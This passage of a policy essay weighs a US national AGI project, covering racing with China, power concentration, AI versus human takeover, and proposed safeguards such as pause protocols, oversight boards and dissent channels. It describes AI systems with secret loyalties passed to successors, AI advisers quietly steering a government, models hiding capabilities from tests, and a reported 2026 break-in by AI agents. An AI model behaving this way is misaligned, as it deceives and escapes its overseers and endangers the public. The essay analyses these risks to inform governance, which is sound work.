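Another error is to count motive changes that would come too late. Someone might put the chance of a motive change at 65 per cent and compare it with the 62 per cent threshold from the version in which a later project might lose its good motive. Starting now would then look slightly better. But if only 40 per cent of those changes would come before the project built a system it couldn't control, q is 26 per cent, which is well below the threshold. Likewise, r shouldn't include the chance that a president founds a safety project after AI has escaped control.

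A late change may still be worth something. For example, if it came after China had sped up but before either country had built superintelligence, the project's value might be 0.60 instead of 0.75. That outcome should then have its own probability and value in the calculation, instead of being counted as a full success or no change.

The last mistake is to compare the projects' risks on the same date instead of at the same level of capability. Suppose that a national project gains the two years that Berg and Ho estimated, so that by 2028 it has systems that the companies wouldn't build until 2030, with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. That is five times the 2 per cent risk from the companies' own systems in 2028. But if the companies would face a 12 per cent risk when they reach the more dangerous systems in 2030, the project is slightly safer.

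The commenter who raised this point about theft thought it applied to almost all the risks. If so, the calculation needs to count the effects of getting there sooner separately. In the example, the project would leave researchers, regulators and diplomats two fewer years to prepare. If those years would have let the companies reduce their risk from 12 to 8 per cent, the companies would be the safer option after all.

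### What a verdict on racing leaves out

A project's effect on racing does not settle whether it is a good idea. For example, a project might make dangerous models harder for terrorists and other weaker thieves to steal. A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post supposed that hackers had a 50 per cent chance of breaking into a central project. If they instead divided their efforts among three companies, with an independent 33 per cent chance against each, they would have a 70 per cent chance of stealing models from at least one. Davidson and Hadshar answered that what matters is whether security is good enough for the risk, and that the government could probably give very strong protection to between two and five projects.

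Astral Codex Ten points out that waiting longer for advanced AI also means living longer with dangers it might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. But it argues that this is a reason to limit a delay to decades rather than centuries. That makes it a weak reason to found a project this year instead of in 2029.

Concentration of power, Davidson and Hadshar's main objection to a single project, is a more serious omission. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* explains why AI could make it easier to seize a government. Large projects have always needed many people, some of whom can refuse to take part. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed 130,000 people at its peak. A leader with enough capable AI systems could carry out an equally large project without persuading anyone that it was right.

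Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, partly for this reason. According to 80,000 Hours, AI could remove that protection in several ways. The armed forces might train military systems to obey one official instead of the law, or a hostile group might hack many of those systems at once. A developer might also build AI with secret loyalties, which would appear to work normally while serving a few people's interests. Those systems could then help train their successors and pass the loyalties on.

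One project would make several of these routes easier. Forethought argues that competing companies have to sell their best systems to keep customers, whereas a sole developer could keep its best systems for itself. Fewer independent experts could discover secret loyalties. The project would also be more closely tied to the government, so fewer separate institutions could resist a president who misused it.

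80,000 Hours illustrates the danger with a fictional project founded out of fear of China. In 2029 the American company Apex AI automates AI research, and its rivals follow within months. The government merges all American AI development under a classified council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president later tries to stop Apex from merging with another company, the council's models predict that China will overtake the United States and the economy will collapse, and the proposal quietly fails. By 2035 Apex's executives could seize full control, but they don't need to, because their systems already shape every important decision.

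The story is an illustration rather than a forecast, but it shows how a project could escape democratic control without an obvious coup. The race with China serves as the excuse for both the secrecy and the rejection of the president's proposal. A project founded for safety would lack that excuse, but it could similarly use the danger of AI to argue that only a few trusted people should have access.

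A dictatorship supported by AI could also last much longer than earlier ones. 80,000 Hours notes that strikes and uprisings would have little force if machines did the work and the fighting. Human dictators eventually die, but AI systems could go on enforcing their wishes. Even a project that behaved well would leave everyone else dependent on its goodwill. People act decently partly because others can hold them to account, and the project's leaders might no longer face that pressure.

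Keeping several companies doesn't remove the danger. Davidson and Hadshar accept that a chief executive in a fierce race might find it easier to justify skipping the checks that would catch secret loyalties. A government project could have rules that limited its powers and gave outside companies access to its models, but the government could withdraw those rules whenever it liked, whereas competing companies have to sell access to survive. Davidson and Hadshar haven't seen a convincing explanation of what would make a project obey its checks once it had become extremely powerful.

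### Adding power to the calculation

Suppose that a single project, now or later, adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a lasting dictatorship, and that such a dictatorship is half as bad as the other catastrophes. This lowers b, g and G by 0.05 each. If the companies stay separate when no better project comes, s doesn't change. q* then rises from 70 to 84 per cent in the first case and from 14 to 32 per cent in the second. If the better alternative is a treaty that keeps several developers, as in Plan A, G doesn't fall either, and q* in the first case is 90 per cent.

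The effect depends heavily on how dangerous someone thinks AI is. Someone who divides every risk in the first case by five gets b = 0.90, g = 0.95, G = 0.97 and s = 0.92. Without the added risk of dictatorship, q* is still exactly 70 per cent, because the advantages of waiting and of a motive change have shrunk in proportion. But the added risk of dictatorship has not shrunk, so subtracting 0.05 for it now raises q* to 140 per cent, which means waiting would be better even if the project were certain to reform.

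This helps to explain why Davidson and Hadshar, who put the risk from misalignment below 10 per cent, are so concerned about concentrated power. Someone who expects misaligned AI to cause a catastrophe about half the time could accept that concern and still support a project. Davidson and Hadshar say that the risk of an AI takeover might outweigh the risk from concentrated power, though they doubted it when they wrote and hadn't modelled the comparison.

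### Would losing control to AI be worse?

The usual reply to the argument about power is that a human dictatorship would be terrible but losing control to AI would be worse. A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post wanted neither a defence official nor a company to control the future for ever, but preferred control by almost any human group to humanity accidentally losing control. On this view, a project that makes dictatorship more likely may still be worthwhile if it makes an AI takeover less likely.

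80,000 Hours accepts that a sole developer could reduce the risk of a takeover and make misuse less likely by giving fewer people access to dangerous capabilities. But regulation, international agreements and technical research might reduce the same risks without concentrating power. A contest to become the sole developer could also make everyone more reckless, because the losers would have so much to fear.

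Davidson and Hadshar told the commenter that it isn't obvious which kind of dictatorship would be worse, and that some human dictatorships could be worse than extinction. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Davidson leaned towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad. His first reason is that developers reward AI systems in training for being kind and honest, whereas evolution often rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it. An average AI might therefore follow human moral standards better than an average person does.

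The AIs or people who seized power would not be average, however. An AI takeover would show that training had failed badly, although the AI might still have fairly good values despite not accepting human control. A person who seized power would probably be unusually selfish, and might be sadistic or vengeful. AI values are much harder to predict than human ones, so the worst AIs could be worse than the worst people. The note also says that future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward success instead of kindness. An AI with goals learned this way might fill the future with things of almost no value to people.

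The note dates from January 2025, and its description of models as nice and honest is harder to accept after OpenAI's agents carried out a break-in in 2026. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people there had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better on average. The commenter also pointed out that readers were treating "might be worse" as a firmer claim than it was.

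The disagreement affects the choice of project because it changes how much weight someone gives to dictatorship. Suppose a single project would reduce the chance of an AI takeover from 10 to 6 per cent but raise the chance of a lasting dictatorship from 3 to 9 per cent. Takeover risk would fall by 4 percentage points and dictatorship risk would rise by 6, so the project is worthwhile only if a dictatorship is less than two-thirds as bad as an AI takeover. Someone who considers it half as bad should support the project, while someone who considers the two equally bad should oppose it.

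Even people who think an AI takeover is far worse than a human one need a reason to think the project would make it less likely. A project founded to beat China might increase both risks, by hurrying towards superintelligence and by putting a few people in charge of it. If it raised the chance of an AI takeover from 10 to 12 per cent, no ranking of the two outcomes could justify it. The reply therefore works much better for a project that is willing to pause. Some precautions can help with both dangers. For example, a thorough search of a model for hidden aims could find loyalty to a human plotter as well as aims of the model's own.

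## If a project goes ahead: terms that would make it race less

The government may start a project to beat China even if some people would rather wait, and a commenter on Forethought's note thought people should prepare for that. The president and a few close advisers would decide whether to merge the AI companies, but they would probably leave the details to lower-level officials, who are easier to reach and have more time to hear arguments. The commenter suggested imagining a call from the president or the defence secretary, asking how to make the project go well.

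Some invented figures show why an adviser might do more good by improving a project's terms than by trying to prevent it. In the first case of the worked calculation, waiting is worth 0.675, and a race-driven project with a 20 per cent chance of a motive change is worth 0.55. Suppose good terms raised that chance to 35 per cent and also made the project slightly safer if its motive didn't change, raising its value in that case from 0.50 to 0.55. The project would then be worth 0.62 overall, still less than waiting. But an adviser with a 1 per cent chance of preventing the project and a 10 per cent chance of improving its terms would do more than five times as much good by working on the terms.

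The easiest terms to get are usually those that don't slow the project, and they do the least to reduce racing. A list of safeguards can also help a bad project get through Congress. An adviser can limit both problems by asking Congress to make the project's funding depend on the terms.

### A ready-made design

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance to work out what such terms should be, without taking a position on whether to centralise. She agrees that the United States should stop autocratic states from using AI to dominate the world, but she wants the project to keep the option of giving up the race. She says there are four priorities but lists only three: keep assessing how hard alignment is, stay able to change course, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI. She also proposes seven more specific safety features.

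| Safety feature | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical teams report dangerous capabilities quickly, and staff can object without risking their jobs |
| Pause protocols | Work stops at agreed thresholds until the teams can show that it is safe to continue |
| Board oversight | Technical experts with legal authority approve or block major steps |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the project's safety practices and another estimates the risk |
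| Geopolitics division | A separate body follows China's progress and plans for crises |
| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check that countries are keeping an AI agreement |
| Automated research plan | The board limits how far AI systems may speed up AI research |

The limit on automated research would slow the project most directly. Hastings-Woodhouse calculates that if AI made development 30 times faster, people might need to spend 30 times as many hours on oversight to keep up. Project leaders who feared losing the race would be tempted to let AI systems do the oversight instead.

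She also concludes that the project would probably have to pause. Her rules require evidence that each new model is safe, and she doubts that anyone can yet produce enough evidence for models much more advanced than those of 2025. Officials who want to win may therefore accept the board and the audits but weaken the evidence requirement that makes them effective.

### Independent intelligence on China

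How hard a project races depends on the lead its managers think they have. Suppose the real lead is six months and a worrying model needs a three-month investigation. Managers who know this can investigate and still be three months ahead. If they believe the lead is only two months, they will expect China to overtake them during the investigation and will probably skip it, so underestimating the lead has the same effect as a real Chinese advance.

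Forethought suspects that such errors are mostly noise, sometimes making a country race too hard and sometimes not hard enough. Hastings-Woodhouse expects a bias, because the people building AGI can justify going faster by exaggerating Chinese progress. She would therefore keep the intelligence body strictly separate from them. The Air Force's inflated forecast of Soviet missiles and Groves's reluctance to accept that there was no German bomb both support this view.

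The intelligence body would use electricity data to estimate what Chinese data centres were doing. It would also study chip smuggling, the effects of export controls and the most important Chinese organisations and researchers. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of R1, a model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. Commentators called it a "Sputnik moment" and American technology shares fell sharply, but later analysis suggested that extending existing trends would have predicted its performance. If an official body had published that forecast, people would have found it much easier to stay calm.

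Separation doesn't guarantee accuracy. The CIA didn't operate missiles, but it still badly overestimated the Soviet force. Analysts outside a project can share its assumptions or want to please the same president. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests putting the body in the Defense Department, which would be a poor choice if that department also ran the project. It would be safer for the analysts to report to Congress as well as the president, and to include dissenting estimates.

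They should also make forecasts that others can score, such as the month in which a Chinese company will match a particular American model. If Chinese companies kept matching American models later than forecast, or if the most alarming estimates appeared just before budget votes, outsiders would have good reason to doubt the body's independence.

Accurate intelligence could increase racing if China turned out to be closer than officials had thought. Because China is much further behind in computing power than in the quality of its models, analysts could make the race look easy or desperate by reporting only one of the two. They should also assess what Chinese leaders want, because a close rival that fears losing control of AI may be willing to accept limits.

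### Written conditions for a pause

A director who has to decide during a crisis whether a danger is serious enough to stop for will be thinking about the project's lead over its rivals. Written conditions for stopping settle the question before anyone knows which model they will delay.

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent risk could have a training run halted at once by asking a designated official. That official would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff might have to justify the halt to the project's auditors and risk monitors within an hour, and a few hours later to the board, which would then decide whether to resume the run. She compares this to Toyota's factories, where anyone on the production line can pull a cord to stop the line.

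The project would also have planned checkpoints before and after pre-training, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before the model gained access to more systems or data. At each one, the technical teams would present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. Work would continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

One precedent for the board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, no more than three from the same party. It can only make recommendations, whereas Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the AGI board binding authority. If the AGI board had five members, the same party limit, and a rule that four must vote to approve a checkpoint, the president's party could never approve one alone, and any two sceptics could block one.

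The conditions could still fail, because a model may recognise a test and hide what it can do. Managers may also find exceptions. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was getting ahead. A national project would have no American competitor, but its managers could use China as an excuse instead. Outsiders should therefore compare successive versions of the conditions. If officials loosen a threshold just before a model reaches it, the conditions are not restraining them. Several years without a pause would also be suspicious, because a convincing safety case is hard to write.

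### Review dates

Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints cover whether a model is safe, but not whether the project still needs to race. Congress could add a check on that by making the authority for larger training runs expire every six months unless the managers showed that China was still racing and that racing was still the best response. In the Manhattan Project, by contrast, the burden of proof fell on those who doubted that Germany was building a bomb.

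The first review should come before the government has spent much money. In the earlier example of a $200 billion weapon that turns out to be worth $150 billion, cancelling it saves money only before the first $50 billion is spent.

Managers could get around a review by finding a new reason for the project, as happened when Japan replaced Germany as the target of the atomic bomb. Congress could require a new vote whenever the reason changed. Reviews could also become routine, especially if Congress included the renewal in a large defence bill. If a review considered only whether China was racing, managers would have a strong incentive to say it was, so the evidence should come from the independent analysts. A failing review would be fairly easy to recognise if the government published a summary, because the managers would repeat the previous year's wording or quietly change the justification.

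### Protected dissent

Junior researchers are the most likely to notice a danger, and they have the most to lose by annoying a director. Several American agencies have channels for dissent, but some only pass complaints on. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process, which has to resolve them. Three people, ideally outside the employee's chain of command, review the case. The employee can stay anonymous by having someone else present the case, and can appeal.

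American law might not protect people who used such a channel. It protects government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but experts disagree so much about AI that a researcher might be unable to prove such a danger. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

Her channel is mainly for technical concerns, and her board would stay out of geopolitics as far as possible. It isn't clear that either would have had to consider an objection like Joseph Rotblat's, which was about the bomb's purpose and not its design. A project that wants to notice when its purpose is out of date should let staff send such objections to whoever conducts the reviews.

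Managers can discourage dissent without banning it. In a small team, colleagues may guess who complained, and security officers can treat an objector as a possible spy, as they did with Rotblat. If a project with thousands of staff recorded no complaints, fear would be a more likely explanation than agreement. Frequent resignations by safety researchers would be another warning sign.

### An open offer to China

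Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that if the project paused because of a serious danger, the United States should tell China, ideally with evidence China could check, and start work on a non-proliferation treaty. Before any emergency, the US government could also publish the limits it would accept if China accepted the same ones. Chinese officials who wanted to slow down would then have a specific proposal to argue for.

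The US and Chinese governments already have somewhere to discuss this. In September they agreed to hold regular talks and to warn each other about serious AI incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

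Neither government has promised to slow down. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Even the warning system is vague, since public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

A serious offer would need a specific limit, a starting date and a way to check compliance. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that one of the Energy Department's national laboratories develop the checks, perhaps using chips that need a licence to run or that cannot join large clusters. The laboratory would be separate from the AGI project and hold fewer secrets, so it could work with foreign researchers. In 1988, while still rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways to verify limits on nuclear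 tests. She cites an estimate that prototypes of a flexible control device for chips would take about 18 months of concentrated work, so a project that expected to need them should start immediately.

An offer carries risks for the country that makes it. If the United States tells China about a pause, China learns that it has a chance to catch up, and evidence of a dangerous capability might help Chinese engineers reproduce that capability. The offer could also be insincere. American officials could propose terms that China was sure to refuse, then use the refusal to justify going faster. A good test of their sincerity is whether they would let Chinese inspectors carry out the same checks in American data centres that they want American inspectors to carry out in China.

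### A project limited to pre-training

Forethought suggests limiting what a central project may do. The project would pre-train models and test their safety, then give several private companies access to models close to its best. The companies would adapt and sell the models. A more detailed version would have more than five such companies and bar the project from selling products, lobbying politicians or charging monopoly prices.

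This would stop American developers from racing to do larger pre-training runs but preserve competition between products. Companies could still race in post-training, the later stages that adapt a model, and might discover methods that made post-training much more dangerous. The project would also do more than its name implies. The detailed version lets it build AI agents for AI research, so it would keep the capability that could most speed up a race with China.

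The hardest part is making the limits last, because they would be, in Forethought's words, "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, makes the related argument that developers must spread power from the start, because centralised methods may never lead to a decentralised future.

Physical controls could make the limits harder to remove. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes kill switches held by several member countries and encrypted model weights split between them. An American version could divide the decryption key among, say, five institutions and require any three to agree before the project could use a model in a new way. A president who controlled two of them would still need a third. But the project could secretly train another model and never divide that model's key, so the institutions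 would also need to know what the project's computers were doing.

The project would probably exceed its limits gradually. It might keep its newest model for a few extra months on security grounds, then start offering services to government departments, then to contractors. Companies could detect some of this if independent testers published how far the companies' models lagged behind the project's best. A steadily growing gap would suggest that the project was keeping its capabilities for itself.

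### Would an Apollo project be better?

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer the Apollo programme as a model because it was public and under civilian control. Their version would fund safety research, energy, education and uses of AI in areas such as healthcare. It would also fund alternatives to the technical approaches that companies favour, and include diplomacy to avoid a dangerous escalation with China. They think a secret military project could start the race the United States wants to avoid, and that China might win it because it is very good at building infrastructure.

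They say the choice is "not merely about branding", and the most important difference is their view of AGI. They expect it to be a general-purpose technology whose benefits depend on how widely people use it, not a "wonder weapon" that gives its inventor a decisive advantage. If officials believed that, they could tolerate coming second for a few months. But if AI could rapidly improve itself into superintelligence, the comparison with ordinary technology would be falsely reassuring.

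An Apollo-style programme would do little to reduce racing between American companies, because Chessen and Martell don't propose merging them. They also present the programme as a way to achieve Trump's goal of global AI dominance. Apollo was a race with a deadline, which made every delay look like a failure. Its openness is more worth copying, since it let outsiders criticise the programme and prompted Kennedy's reviews. An AGI project could match some of that openness by publishing its budget, its pause conditions and most of its safety failures.

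The project's name probably matters less than davekasten and others feared in 2024, because China is now paying attention to AI anyway. After the September summit, each government used the name it preferred. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)), while the Chinese government's English statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), described the same talks as a dialogue on "AI". A name can still do harm in the US, because Congress will expect something called a Manhattan Project to produce a decisive weapon before the enemy does. Changing what Congress measures would help more than changing the name. If the law set no deadline and required managers to be judged partly on whether they stopped when they should have, a pause would be easier to defend.

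### Judging a project from outside

Outsiders would see little of a secret project, and its managers would have reasons to sound responsible. The most useful evidence that it isn't racing is therefore behaviour that would set back a project still trying to win.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a project's motive has improved, and the president then gives a speech about safety. If a reformed project would produce such a speech 90 per cent of the time and an unreformed one 60 per cent of the time, the observer should raise the estimate only to about 27 per cent. A three-month halt confirmed by outside inspectors is much stronger evidence. If reformed projects would halt like this half the time and unreformed ones 5 per cent of the time, the estimate should rise from 20 to about 71 per cent.

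The checklist below applies this to the terms above. No single entry is decisive. If a project publishes nothing, we should not assume that it meets the terms.

| What to check | The motive may be improving if | The motive may be hardening if |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for money | Managers ask for time and staff to solve safety problems | Every request depends on staying ahead of China |
| A failed safety test | Work stops and outside experts see the evidence | Managers retrain the model and keep to the schedule |
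| Pause conditions | They stay in place when a model reaches them | Officials loosen them as a model approaches |
| Intelligence on China | Analysts publish forecasts, errors and disagreements | Officials release only the alarming estimates |
| Reviews of the project's purpose | Some reviews reduce or delay the work | Managers replace the original reason with a new one |
| Staff who object | They stay, and some win their cases | They resign, or nobody objects at all |
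| Access for companies | The gap between their models and the project's best stays small | The project keeps its best models for longer each time |
| Offers to China | They include limits and inspections that would bind both countries | Talks continue for years without a limit or a date |
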